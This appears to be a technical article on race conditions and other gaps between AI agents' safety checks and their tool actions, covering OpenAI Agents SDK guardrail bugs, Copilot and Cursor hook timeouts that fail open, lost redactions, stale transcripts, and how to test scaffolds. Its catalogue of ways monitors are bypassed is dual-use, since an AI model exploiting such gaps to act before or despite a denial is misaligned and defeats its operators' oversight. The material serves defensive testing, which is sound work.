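# Testing agent software for race conditions in its safety checks

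## What is a race between a safety check and an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to read files, run commands, send messages or change database records. The model only produces text. The scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, calls it, runs the tools it requests and applies safety checks. Some of those checks run at the same time as the actions they are meant to stop. The action can then go ahead even when the check gives the right answer, because the answer arrives too late or no code reads it. This is a race condition, a kind of fault that programmers of operating systems and databases have dealt with for decades. Race conditions are hard to test for because the same program with the same inputs can work correctly on a thousand runs and fail on the next.

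### The scaffold's loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop in the toolkit behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is only a request, such as a shell command with its arguments. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A quick question may take one or two rounds, and a large change to a codebase can take dozens of calls.

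Safety checks sit between the request and its execution. A monitor is any component that judges a proposed or completed action, whether a rule, a script, a second model or a person. A verdict is the monitor's decision about one action, such as allow or deny. The effect is the change that the tool call makes in the world, as distinct from the request to make it. The two main ways developers attach monitors are hooks and guardrails. A hook is a developer-supplied program that the scaffold calls at a fixed point, often just before each tool call. A guardrail is a check that an agent framework runs on inputs, outputs or tool calls.

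In the simplest arrangement, the agent waits for the safety check to finish before it acts. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, call this an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. The monitor suspends the call, works out what state the call would produce and tests that state against a policy. Then it either lets the tool run or discards the projected state and tells the agent why. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026) works similarly, with one operation that checks a proposed call against the record of earlier calls and another that adds the finished call to the record. Hooks in Claude Code's toolkit also make the agent wait by default. A developer can switch a hook to asynchronous mode, but Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* restricts that mode to jobs like logging, because the agent has already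 moved on by the time such a hook finishes, so the hook can't block anything.

### Why developers run checks concurrently

Developers may let an agent act before a safety check finishes because waiting for the check adds latency. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed three language-model monitors on AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for tool-using agents. The fastest, *StepGuard*'s own, took about 600 milliseconds per tool call, and the other two took roughly 900. At a little over four calls per task, the fastest monitor added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total task time. Simple rules add almost no delay. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), going from no monitors to eight that return immediately added less than a millisecond at a tool call. The pressure to avoid waiting therefore comes from slow monitors (models, remote services, people), which are the ones a developer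 would want for the hard cases.

A seven per cent slowdown hardly matters to a job that runs overnight, but it matters more in a chat window. OpenAI's tutorial *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) therefore recommends sending the guardrail's model call at the same time as the main one and withholding the main reply if the guardrail is triggered. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* also gives response time as the reason to run several checks at once.

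Running the check in parallel with the agent is a good trade-off for a chat reply, since the scaffold can discard an unwanted reply, but it can't undo an email that a tool has already sent. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the manual page for its TypeScript agent framework, makes parallel mode the default for checks on user input and warns that the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent too early would be too costly or too risky.

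### How tasks interleave without threads

A scaffold can have races even on a single processor. It spends most of its time waiting for models and tools to respond, and programs like this are often built around an event loop. The Python documentation's *A Conceptual Overview of asyncio* explains that an event loop keeps a collection of tasks and runs them one at a time. Each task keeps control until it finishes or pauses to wait for something, and then the loop picks another. A place where control can pass from one task to another is called a scheduling point. Between two scheduling points, a task runs without interruption from the other tasks on its loop.

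In Python, the keyword *await* marks the places where a task may pause, though not every *await* lets other tasks run. Awaiting a separate, unfinished task does, but awaiting an asynchronous function directly does so only if something inside that function pauses. In an example from the Python documentation, the main routine schedules task B and then awaits function A three times, and A's message appears three times before B's. If the programmer leaves A and B unchanged but wraps each call to A in its own task, B's message comes first.

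An interleaving is one order in which the steps of concurrent tasks can run. In a program that runs on an event loop, a step is the code between one scheduling point and the next. Each task's steps always stay in order, but the way steps from different tasks mix can vary.

### Race conditions, and the gap between check and use

Netzer and Miller, in *What Are Race Conditions?*, complained that researchers had never agreed on what the term meant. Xu (2025), in *Race condition and data race*, borrows a workable definition from Wikipedia for a university course: a program has a race condition when its behaviour depends on the order or timing of events it does not control. This dependence is a bug if some possible order gives an unacceptable result, and harmless otherwise.

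A data race has a narrower definition than a race condition. Regehr's *Race Condition vs. Data Race* describes it as two threads accessing the same memory location at the same time, with at least one of them writing and no lock to force an order. Tasks on a single event loop can't have data races with one another because only one runs at a time. They can still have race conditions, which a tool that looks only for data races will miss.

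The type of race condition that matters most for safety checks is time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). A program checks that a condition holds and then acts on it, but the condition changes in between. MITRE's *CWE-367* is the entry for this fault in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* lists 1,408 vulnerabilities under that entry.

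Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to agents. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that such a fault could occur in 56 of them. For example, an early call might read an inbox or a calendar, and a later call might assume that nothing has changed since. In the tasks set in the chat program Slack, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and the model spent nearly all of that time processing the first result before making the second call. Few others had studied the problem by mid-2026, when the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only two papers on it.

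In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a safety check on a real database. Their program read a record, checked that the proposed change was safe and then wrote it, while a second program altered the record between the check and the write. Across all the scripted trials, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as when the program did no checking, so the check contributed nothing in those trials. The figure doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use, because they forced the second program to act between the check and the write.

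### A first example: late denial

Most of what follows uses two small examples. In *late denial*, the scaffold keeps a stop flag, which starts out clear. The agent's task is to read the flag (A1), then run the tool if A1 found the flag clear (A2). The monitor's task is to read the proposed call (M1), then set the flag because the call should not run (M2). The monitor's judgement is always correct. If each task's steps stay in sequence, the four steps can occur in six possible orders.

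| Order | What A1 finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A1 A2 M1 M2 | clear | The tool runs before the monitor has looked at the call |
| A1 M1 A2 M2 | clear | The tool runs while the monitor is still judging |
| M1 A1 A2 M2 | clear | The tool runs while the monitor is still judging |
| A1 M1 M2 A2 | clear | The tool runs although the flag is already set |
| M1 A1 M2 A2 | clear | The tool runs although the flag is already set |
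| M1 M2 A1 A2 | set | The tool does not run |

Only the order M1 M2 A1 A2 stops the tool. The two orders just above it in the table would confuse anyone debugging this, because a log would show the denial before the effect. In both, the agent's task read the flag before the denial and then acted on the old value. Removing the scheduling point between A1 and A2 makes them a single step and eliminates those two orders, but it does not fix the fault. The tool still runs in two of the three remaining orders, because nothing makes the agent's task wait for a verdict.

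### A second example: changed after approval

Here the agent's task waits for the monitor's approval, but the tool call's arguments can change between the check and the call. The task has 21 steps. The first 19 are preparation, the 20th checks that the arguments are the ones the monitor approved, and the 21st executes the call with whatever the arguments are at that moment. A second task has a single step, which rewrites the arguments.

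The second task could be innocent, such as a guardrail that strips a password out of a request. NVIDIA warns that checks that alter the input can cause race conditions when they run in parallel, and Anthropic tells writers of hooks to return a new object instead of changing the original arguments.

The rewriting step can fall in any of 22 places. In 20 of them it comes before the check at step 20, which then finds arguments that nobody approved and refuses the call. In one it comes after step 21, when the tool has already run with the approved arguments. In the last it comes between steps 20 and 21, so the check passes and the tool then runs with the wrong arguments. This failure is possible only because there is a scheduling point between the check and the execution. A developer could create such a point by accident, by adding a log message there that waits for the disk.

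### How many orders there are

For tasks with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ steps, the number of interleavings is

(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)! ÷ (k₁! × k₂! × … × kₙ!)

where k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k. The top line counts every way of lining up all the steps. Most of those line-ups scramble the steps within some task, and of the k! ways to arrange one task's steps only one is in the right sequence, hence the division. For late denial this gives 4! ÷ (2! × 2!) = 6, and for changed after approval 22! ÷ (21! × 1!) = 22.

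The number of possible interleavings grows rapidly as tasks are added. Two tasks of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings. Five tasks of ten steps have about 4.8 × 10³¹, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need around 1.5 quadrillion years. Five tasks is a realistic number, since Claude Code's toolkit can run several read-only tools at once. An agent running one monitor and three file searches already has five tasks, counting the agent itself.

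The formula assumes that every task is ready from the start and that none has to wait for another. In real programs some tasks do have to wait, and each wait rules out some orders, but usually far too many remain to list by hand. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) adds that testers struggle even to measure what share of the possible interleavings their tests have covered.

### Why rerunning a test repeats the same few orders

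Ordinary test runs can miss the one failing order in 22 because they don't choose an order at random. If each run drew one of the 22 at random, a hundred runs would hit the failing order with a probability of about 99%. But an event loop takes up its jobs "generally (but not always) in order", as the Python documentation puts it, so a program that schedules the same tasks in the same way tends to run them in the same sequence. Tests also usually replace the slow parts with stand-ins that answer at once. If a stand-in monitor never pauses and the test happens to start the monitor's task first, every run will produce M1 M2 A1 A2 and pass. In production, the real monitor takes 600 milliseconds, and the tool finishes long before the denial arrives.

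OpenAI's 2023 tutorial starts a guardrail and the main model call as two tasks that are meant to run in parallel. The printed output of five runs shows the same order each time: the guardrail starts and finishes, then the main call starts and finishes. Neither function contains a scheduling point, because each makes its request in a way that blocks the whole event loop until the response comes back. In two of the runs the guardrail rejected the request, but the main call still ran to its end before the program acted on the rejection. This wasted only the price of an unused reply. If the second task had been running a tool, the tool would have finished before the denial took effect, and the program would still have printed that the guardrail had triggered.

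With real network calls, timing varies from run to run, but often too little to change the order of events. If a verdict takes 600 milliseconds and the tool starts after 5 milliseconds, a variation of 50 milliseconds either way never changes which comes first. Heavy load makes the timing vary somewhat more. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) acknowledges that load makes wider coverage more likely, but notes that the scheduler still determines which orders occur, and argues that the choice of interleavings matters more than the amount of testing.

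Developers face the same problem when they try to reproduce a failure that a user has reported. *Taming the Concurrency* (2014) observes that repeating the same inputs is usually enough to reproduce a bug in a single-threaded program. In a concurrent program, the result also depends on the order of the steps, which a developer cannot control with an ordinary test.

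## Where have such races appeared in agent software?

Most public evidence of these faults comes from bug reports, release notes and product manuals. These sources show which orders of events agent software has allowed, but not how often they caused harm. The documented cases take four forms: the check runs alongside the action and finishes too late; the scaffold receives a verdict but never reads it; the check times out and the scaffold treats the missing verdict as permission; or the monitor judges outdated information.

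### Checks that run beside the action

The most extensively documented case is in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a free toolkit for building agents that OpenAI released in March 2025. An input guardrail in this toolkit checks the user's first message. If the guardrail finds a violation, the toolkit raises an exception, which stops the current work and reports an error to the code that started that work.

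Within weeks of the release, rach (2025), a user of the toolkit, pointed out in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that version 0.0.7 started the guardrail and the agent's first step together. In rach's example, an agent with access to a file system could delete a file while the guardrail against deleting files was still running. rach submitted a change that made the agent wait, but a maintainer closed it three days later, calling the parallel start "the intended/documented behavior". Anyone who wanted the check to come first could call it in their own code before starting the agent. When asked why, the maintainer said that the parallel start reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress by the time the guardrail passes.

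That answer works for the use described in OpenAI's manual, where a cheap model stops an expensive one from doing a user's maths homework, but not for an agent that deletes files.

Two more reports in 2025, issues 889 and 991 in the project's tracker, described tools that ran even though a guardrail had tripped. In issue 991, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc reported that in version 0.1.0 the tools ran after the program had received the guardrail's exception, not while a slow guardrail was still checking the input. The tool calls appeared in the traces on OpenAI's dashboard. A program with this fault can tell its user that it has blocked a request and then carry the request out.

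This happened because the toolkit started its two tasks with *asyncio.gather*, a Python function that runs several tasks concurrently and waits for all their results. According to the Python documentation, when one task raises an exception, *gather* by default passes it immediately to the waiting code and does not cancel the other tasks. The event loop keeps running them, even though no code is waiting for their results any more.

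Suppose that the guardrail needs 0.6 seconds and the main model takes 2 seconds to reply:

| Time | Guardrail's task | Agent's task | Program that started both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the message to a small model | Sends the message to the main model | Waits |
| 0.6 s | Trips and ends with an exception | Is still waiting for the reply | Receives the exception and reports a blocked request |
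| 2.0 s | | Receives a reply that requests a tool call | Has moved on |
| 2.1 s | | Runs the tool | Has moved on |

The guardrail was 1.5 seconds ahead of the tool here, so a single instruction to cancel the agent's task would have been enough to stop the tool.

Turning on *gather*'s *return_exceptions* option makes matters worse. *gather* then puts exceptions in its list alongside ordinary results and returns the list once every task has ended, so the program would detect the tripped guardrail only after the tool had run. Cancelling the *gather* call itself also cancels all of its unfinished tasks, but cancelling one of those tasks does not cancel the call.

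The fault can affect customers even when a developer's short test script doesn't reveal it. Developers usually start such a script with *asyncio.run*, which cancels any unfinished tasks when the main routine ends. If the script stops at the exception, Python cancels the agent's task at 0.6 seconds and the tool never runs. A web server keeps its event loop running for days, so the abandoned task has time to run the tool.

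Python 3.11 added a stricter alternative, *TaskGroup*, which cancels the remaining tasks when one of them fails. The agent framework LangGraph behaves similarly. On the forum of LangGraph's maker, LangChain, a user called gui asked in *Interrupt parallel branch execution* how to stop an agent as soon as a parallel guardrail failed. The suggested fix was to have the guardrail raise a real exception. LangGraph waits for the first task to finish and, if that task raised an exception, cancels every sibling still running.

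Cancelling a task doesn't always stop it, though. Python raises an exception inside the task the next time the event loop runs it, and the task's code can catch that exception and carry on. Cancelling also can't stop a tool that runs in a separate thread, because Python has no way to stop a thread from outside. Cancelling would have helped in the table above, where the guardrail finished before the model replied. If the guardrail had taken 2.2 seconds, the tool would still have run before the guardrail finished.

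In October 2025 a contributor, RVV-karma, proposed a setting called *run_in_parallel*. When a developer sets it to false, the toolkit uses blocking mode, finishing the guardrail before it starts the agent. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, lists the setting under version 0.6.0. In accompanying text for the manual, RVV-karma recommended parallel mode for low latency and blocking mode for saving money and "preventing race conditions". The maintainers had turned down roughly the same behavior in April but now accepted it as an option.

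Parallel mode was still the default in September 2026, according to Arcjet, a security company that was comparing its own product with OpenAI's guardrails. In OpenAI's current guide, the example of a blocking guardrail has to turn parallel mode off explicitly. A developer who adds a guardrail without changing the settings still gets the March 2025 behavior.

NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists a fix that makes the TypeScript edition of the toolkit wait for parallel guardrails before it resolves the turn, the step where it acts on the model's reply. This is a compromise, because the guardrail still overlaps with the model call, where most of the waiting is, but not with the tools. The fix covers runs that return their result in one piece, but not streaming runs, which deliver it bit by bit.

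Even blocking mode protects less than a developer might expect, because an input guardrail checks only the message that starts the run, not the tool calls that the model requests later. OpenAI provides separate tool guardrails that run before and after each call to a particular tool. In the TypeScript edition, these cover functions that the developer has written, but not the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches to files, which are among the tools with the most serious effects.

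Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, avoids a late check by not offering its session-start hook in cloud agents. Cursor's *Hooks* explains that these agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment where hooks do not load, so the hook would fire only after the agent's first write. Leaving it out seems better than offering a hook that runs at the wrong time.

### Verdicts that no code reads

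A program can wait for a guardrail to finish and still ignore its result. The change that introduced *run_in_parallel* was meant to make the agent wait, but it nearly had this flaw.

When a guardrail trips in an ordinary run of the Agents SDK, the guardrail code raises an exception, so nothing after it can execute. In a streaming run, the guardrail code instead puts its result in a queue that another part of the program reads later. A reviewer of the proposed change noticed that in a streaming run, the new code waited for the blocking guardrail and, because no exception was raised, started the agent's turn even when the guardrail had tripped.

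OpenAI's released code includes the missing step. After the blocking guardrails finish, a streaming run checks their results before calling the model and raises the exception itself if any guardrail has tripped.

A similar fault lasted longer in streaming runs with parallel guardrails. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* includes a fix described as "stop streamed tool execution after known input guardrail tripwire". As "known" implies, the guardrail's result was available in time, but the code that runs tools did not check it.

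In *late denial*, this corresponds to an agent's task that skips A1, the step that reads the stop flag. The tool then runs whatever the order of the steps, even if the monitor finishes long before the agent does anything. Such a fault is easy to find and reproduce without a special scheduler. But a test has to use the streaming path and check whether the tool ran, because one that checks only the guardrail's answer will pass despite the fault.

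Hook systems can also lose a verdict because of how the output is formatted. In Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, a hook gives its verdict by printing a short text in JSON, a common format for structured data. The hook must print exactly one decision. If it prints two, Copilot joins them, fails to parse the result and treats the hook as having produced no output, so a script that prints "deny" twice and exits normally doesn't deny the action. Copilot removes progress messages before parsing, but it recognises only those that fit on one line, so a progress message spread over several lines can invalidate the denial printed after it.

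When Copilot hooks return conflicting decisions, the outcome depends on when they run. *preToolUse* hooks run before each tool call, and a single denial blocks the call. *permissionRequest* hooks run when a call needs permission, and later outputs override earlier ones, so an "allow" from the last hook replaces a "deny" from the first. Moving a check from one event to the other therefore changes how its decision is combined with the others, even if the check's code stays the same.

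Some hook responses have no effect at certain points. In Cursor, a hook can return "ask" to have a person decide. This response is valid before shell commands, but in the general hook that runs before every tool, Cursor accepts "ask" as well-formed and does not currently enforce it. In the hook that runs before the agent starts a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the work), Cursor treats "ask" as a denial. A hook at the start of a session can return an instruction not to continue, but the session starts anyway because Cursor does not wait for that hook.

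Copilot has a comparable gap for prompts. A hook can return an edited version of the user's prompt, for example with a password removed, but Copilot uses the edit only if the hook belongs to a program built on its developer kit. If the hook is an ordinary script or web service, Copilot ignores its output at that point and sends the original prompt to the model.

GitHub and Cursor document all of these rules, so they are not really bugs in the products. Faults arise when a developer writing a check reasonably assumes that any well-formed answer will take effect. Testing the check once by hand, with a call it should deny, would expose most of these faults.

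### Timeouts that count as permission

A scaffold that waits for its monitor needs a timeout. When the timeout expires, the scaffold can either block the action (failing closed) or let it proceed (failing open). The same choice arises when the monitor crashes or returns unreadable output.

Failing open after a timeout brings back the race that waiting was supposed to remove, because the scaffold blocks the action only if the monitor's denial arrives before the timer runs out.

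Copilot denies a tool call if a *preToolUse* hook script crashes or exits with a nonzero code, even if the script had already printed "allow". But if the script exceeds its time limit, 30 seconds by default, Copilot stops it, shows a warning and sends the call through the normal permission flow as if the hook had not run. It does this even for hooks that a company's administrators install as policy. GitHub lists no setting that makes a timeout deny the call, and explains that "a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls".

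Hooks that call a web service are even more permissive. If the request times out, hits a network error or gets an error code from the server, the tool call goes to the normal permission flow.

When a hook times out on a developer's own machine, the normal flow may still prompt the user, who can then refuse. Copilot's cloud agent has no user to prompt and runs with all tool permissions granted in advance, so the tool runs if the hook times out.

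The cloud agent also runs behind a firewall that by default allows connections only to GitHub and Copilot addresses. If a company's hook sends each proposed call to its own policy server, and nobody has added a firewall rule for that server, every check will fail and every call will go ahead. The agent's work will still look normal, so the developer should confirm that the server received a request.

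Cursor fails open in more situations, but the developer can reverse this. By default Cursor lets the action through when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. Setting *failClosed* to true on a hook makes it block the action in all three cases. Cursor recommends the setting for security-critical hooks that run before MCP tools, which are external tools connected through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The two products compare as follows:

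| What goes wrong | Copilot, script before a tool call | Cursor, default | Cursor with *failClosed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hook crashes | Denies the call | Lets the action through | Blocks the action |
| The hook times out | Uses the normal permission flow | Lets the action through | Blocks the action |
| The hook exits normally but prints invalid JSON | Uses the normal permission flow | Lets the action through | Blocks the action |

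In both Claude Code and Cursor, a script can deny a call by exiting with code 2. Cursor does this for compatibility with Claude Code.

If a Claude Code hook exits with code 0 and prints nothing, the call continues through the normal permission flow, because "staying silent doesn't approve it" (Anthropic, *Hooks reference*). In early 2026, a call also continued to that flow when a hook script exited with any code other than 0 or 2, or when a hook's web service timed out. Hooks in asynchronous mode can't block a call.

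Claude Code can be stricter with its built-in monitor than with hooks. In auto mode, the monitor is a classifier, a model that judges whether tool calls are acceptable, and it makes decisions that the user would otherwise make. Anthropic says that auto mode's denials include some where the classifier produced no verdict. After an ordinary denial, a hook can tell the agent's model that it may retry the call, but Claude Code ignores that message if there was no verdict.

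A check can also fail in ways that no rule about crashes or timeouts covers. The opening example in Anthropic's reference is a script that denies shell commands containing *rm -rf*, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script uses a program called jq to extract the command from its input, and Anthropic tells readers to install jq first. On a machine without jq, the extracted text is empty, the search for *rm -rf* finds nothing, and the script exits with code 0. Claude Code gets the same result when the script checks a command and finds nothing to block. Exiting with code 2 when the command is empty would prevent this.

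Configuration mistakes can also silently remove a check. Developers can limit a GitHub Copilot hook to certain tools with a text pattern, but Copilot skips the hook if the pattern is invalid. If one entry in a hook file is malformed, Copilot drops that entry, logs the problem and loads the rest.

These differences matter more because the products can share hooks. Copilot's command-line version loads hooks from Claude Code's settings files in a project, and Cursor can load them too, so a team may write one script and run it under all three. If that script crashes with exit code 1 before a tool call, Copilot denies the call, but Cursor allows it by default.

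Thirty seconds is a generous limit for most automated monitors. The language-model monitors timed in *StepGuard* took between 0.6 and 0.9 seconds per call, so they would have to take more than thirty times as long to reach Copilot's limit. A random timeout on a single call is therefore unlikely. A timeout is more likely to come from an outage, which affects every call while it lasts, so the agent would work without its monitor until somebody read the warnings. A person who has to read and approve a command, however, can easily take longer than thirty seconds.

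OpenAI has taken both positions, for different purposes. Its separate library, also called Guardrails, checks what goes into and comes out of a model. The library's *Quickstart* describes a default that treats a guardrail that fails to execute as one that did not trip. For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The difference is defensible because a chat filter that blocks every conversation during an outage takes the whole service down, whereas an agent probing a company's network can stop until its reviewer is back.

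### Monitors that judge stale or altered information

A monitor often needs the conversation as well as the proposed call, for example to judge whether the user wanted a folder deleted. Claude Code gives each hook the path of a transcript file, but this file may lag behind the conversation. Suppose a user asks the agent to clear out a folder and then writes that one file in it must stay. A hook that reads the transcript too early will miss the correction and approve a call that the user has just ruled out.

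Sending the monitor the information it needs along with the call is safer. Before each tool call, Cursor sends the hook the tool's arguments, the working directory and the agent's accompanying message. When a subagent finishes, GitHub includes the full text of its answer in the hook's input. A hook that relies only on its input can't be misled by an out-of-date file, although it may still lack the wider context.

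Several monitors can also interfere with one another. Copilot lets hooks rewrite a subagent's answer before the main agent receives it. Every hook gets the same original text, and if more than one returns a new version, Copilot uses only the last one. GitHub gives the example of one hook that redacts sensitive details and another that formats the text. If the formatter runs last, its version replaces the redacted one, and the main agent receives the sensitive details.

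Database programmers call this a lost update: two tasks read the same value, each writes a changed version, and the later write erases the earlier one. Copilot runs its hooks in a fixed order, so the result is the same every time. When checks run in parallel, the result can depend on timing. NVIDIA says parallel running is most effective for checks that are independent and share no state. A developer who needs both redaction and formatting in Copilot can put them in one script.

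The monitor's rules can also be out of date. Companies can use Cursor's web dashboard to send hooks to every employee's machine, and the machines synchronise every thirty minutes. If an administrator adds a ban at noon, some agents may work under the old rules until half past twelve.

The agent itself can also act on stale information. Lilienthal and Hong turned their 66 AgentDojo tasks into TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this fault, and used it to test three countermeasures borrowed from ordinary computer security.

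The first is prompt rewriting, which rewords the user's request before the agent plans, to make the plan less likely to leave a gap between a check and the action that depends on it. This reduced vulnerable plans by only 3%. Rewording a request does little to change the agent's tools or the order in which the task requires them.

State integrity monitoring looks for these races by watching the agent's tool calls for one that checks something and a later one that relies on the result. Automated detection reached an accuracy of at most 25%, which is too low for a safety check to rely on. Detection is difficult because reading a calendar and then booking a meeting is a normal sequence, and the tool calls alone don't show whether anyone else edited the calendar in between.

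Tool fusing gave the largest improvement, shortening the vulnerable interval by 95%. It combines the tool that checks and the tool that acts into one, so the model no longer has to process one result before requesting the next call. A 95% reduction would cut the average gap of 1.7 seconds in the Slack tasks to less than a tenth of a second. But a developer has to foresee which tools belong together, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from combining tools in ways that nobody planned.

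With all three countermeasures in place, the rate of such faults in actual agent runs fell from 12% to 8%, so two thirds of them remained. Both rates are far below the 85% of tasks (56 of 66) in which the fault was possible in principle, because an agent may take a different route through a task and never create the gap. Fusing makes the bad order less likely but doesn't rule it out. A fused tool still reads first and acts second, and another program can intervene between the two unless the tool performs them as one indivisible operation. In *changed after approval*, a single scheduling point was enough to let this happen.

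TOCTOU-Bench tests the agent's own checks, such as looking at a calendar before booking a meeting, rather than a safety monitor's verdicts. A monitor that judges the booking from what the agent read has the same problem, and it lengthens the gap between reading and acting. If the agent takes 1.7 seconds to propose the booking after reading the calendar and the monitor takes another 0.6 seconds to approve it, the information is 2.3 seconds old when the tool runs. Making the agent wait for the monitor prevents a denial from arriving too late, but it also leaves more time for conditions to change before the action.

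Human approval can extend the delay to hours or days. When a tool in the Agents SDK needs approval, the run pauses and returns a saved state, which the developer's program can store and resume once a person has decided. OpenAI's example is an agent that tries to cancel order 123. The saved state keeps the proposed call, but the order itself can change in the meantime. If the agent makes the request on Monday, the parcel ships on Tuesday, and the manager approves the request on Wednesday, the tool will try to cancel an order that has already shipped, unless it checks the order again when it acts.

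## What must a test check, and what must it control?

A test for a race between a check and an action needs an oracle, the part of a test that determines whether a run was correct. The test must also deliberately produce the event orders that could expose the race, so it has to control whatever normally determines the order: the speed of the model and the monitor, the clock, and which task the event loop runs next.

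### The safety property

A trace is the list of events that a test records during one run, in the order in which they happened. For a safety check, three kinds of event are enough: allow verdicts, deny verdicts and effects. Every event carries the identifier of its tool call, and allow verdicts and effects also carry the arguments. The safety property is a condition on the trace:

*Before every effect there is an allow verdict for the same call with the same arguments, and no deny verdict for that call lies between the two.*

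In *late denial*, the tool wrongly runs in five of the six orders. Requiring an earlier allow verdict catches all five, because the monitor never allows the call. The simpler rule that no effect may follow a denial would miss three of them, because in those the tool runs before the monitor has set the flag. The condition on arguments catches the failing order of *changed after approval*, where the monitor approved the call but the tool runs with other arguments.

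A short Python function can check the property:

```python
def violations(trace):
    allowed = {}          # call identifier -> approved arguments
    bad = []
    for event in trace:
        if event.kind == "allow":
            allowed.setdefault(event.call, []).append(event.arguments)
        elif event.kind == "deny":
            allowed.pop(event.call, None)
        elif event.arguments not in allowed.get(event.call, []):
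            bad.append(event)
    return bad
```

If several monitors must all approve a call, the function needs a separate record for each. Otherwise an allow verdict from one monitor would hide an earlier denial from another.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) collects rules of this kind from research on agent reliability. For example, an agent may not delete a resource unless it already owns it, and may not use a permission after someone has revoked it. A third rule requires a confirmation token to match the one from the earlier request and forbids using it twice. The safety property above doesn't forbid reuse, so a scaffold that retries a payment could pay twice on one approval without violating it. For tools that are unsafe to repeat, the test should also count how many times each call takes effect.

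Barke and Murali also warn that the same run can pass or fail depending on how the test turns it into a trace. In their example, an agent holds a resource and hands the work to a subagent. The run obeys the rule against acquiring a resource twice if the log places the agent's release before the subagent starts, but breaks it if the log places the release after the subagent finishes.

When a monitor on another machine withdraws its approval, it is unclear when the test should log the verdict. The fair moment is when the verdict reaches the scaffold's process, because no scaffold can react to a denial that is still crossing the network. The test should log the verdict before any of the scaffold's own code handles it, because otherwise a verdict that no code reads would be missing from the trace.

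### Why an exception is the wrong oracle

A guardrail test must check whether the tools ran, because a guardrail can raise its exception without stopping them. In the OpenAI fault that adeelmc reported, the program received the exception and the tools ran anyway. The obvious test, which sends a forbidden request and checks only for the exception, would have passed. *Late denial* has the same problem. Suppose the scaffold raises an exception whenever the monitor sets the stop flag. The monitor sets it in all six orders, so the test always passes, even though the tool should never run and does run in five of them.

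A log of effects avoids this, as long as the tool itself writes each entry at the moment it would cause the effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* uses such a log, which it calls an effect ledger, to test AgenticRV, Angelo Ferrando's framework for attaching monitors to agents. Ferrando decided in advance which requests were unsafe and compared that list with the ledger, without relying on the monitors' verdicts.

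The test should also catch the exception, keep the event loop running until nothing is left to do, and only then check the log for effects. If the test stops at the exception, *asyncio.run* cancels the abandoned agent task.

### When does blocking prevent every unsafe effect?

The trace property is about whether the scaffold obeys its monitors. Ferrando asks when a monitored scaffold keeps the whole sequence of effects within a policy, and gives a short proof that relies on four assumptions.

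Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect that a pending call would have, and *L* the set of effect sequences that the policy counts as safe. *L* contains the empty sequence. If it contains a sequence, it also contains every beginning of that sequence, so a run that has become unsafe can't become safe again later. The assumptions are:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the scaffold holds the call until the monitors have answered.
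2. Decisions and effects take place one at a time, so the check looks at the actual *u*.
3. If *u* followed by *x* would fall outside *L*, a mandatory monitor rejects the call, and the scaffold waits for that monitor.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the check, stops the call from running.

The proof is by induction on the number of completed effects. At the start there are none, and the empty sequence is in *L*. Now suppose that *u* is in *L* and a call with effect *x* arrives. If the scaffold blocks the call, *u* does not change. If the scaffold releases it, *u* followed by *x* must be in *L*, since otherwise a monitor would have rejected the call (assumption 3) and the rejection would have stopped it (assumption 4). Assumption 1 rules out any other way for the sequence to grow, and assumption 2 ensures that *x* is appended to the same *u* that the monitor checked.

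Concurrency can make assumption 2 false. Ferrando warns that, even with an ordered log of events, concurrent operations need either an atomic check and release or a separate argument that those particular operations can't interfere with each other. Atomic means that nothing else can happen between judging a call and releasing it.

Suppose a policy limits an agent to $100 of payments, and the agent requests two $60 payments at the same time. The monitor checks each against an empty history and allows both, so the agent spends $120. Each payment has its own allow verdict, so the function above reports no violation. A test for a policy that spans several calls therefore has to compare the finished log with the policy as well as with the verdicts.

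### A test for each assumption

Each assumption suggests a test that a developer can run against a real scaffold:

| Assumption | What the test does | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes the check | Denies everything, and requests every tool by every route | No effects |
| One decision and effect at a time | Requests two calls that are safe separately but not together, and varies the order | Never both effects |
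| A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe call | Requests known unsafe calls with the production monitors and settings | No unsafe effects |
| Rejection or failure stops the call | Makes the monitor crash, hang, answer late or return nonsense | No effects |

The deny-everything test is the easiest of these to run, because it needs no control over timing, and it probably finds the most problems. It exposes the streaming runs that skipped a tripped guardrail and the built-in tools that tool guardrails don't cover. "Every route" should include subagents and runs that resume after a person's approval.

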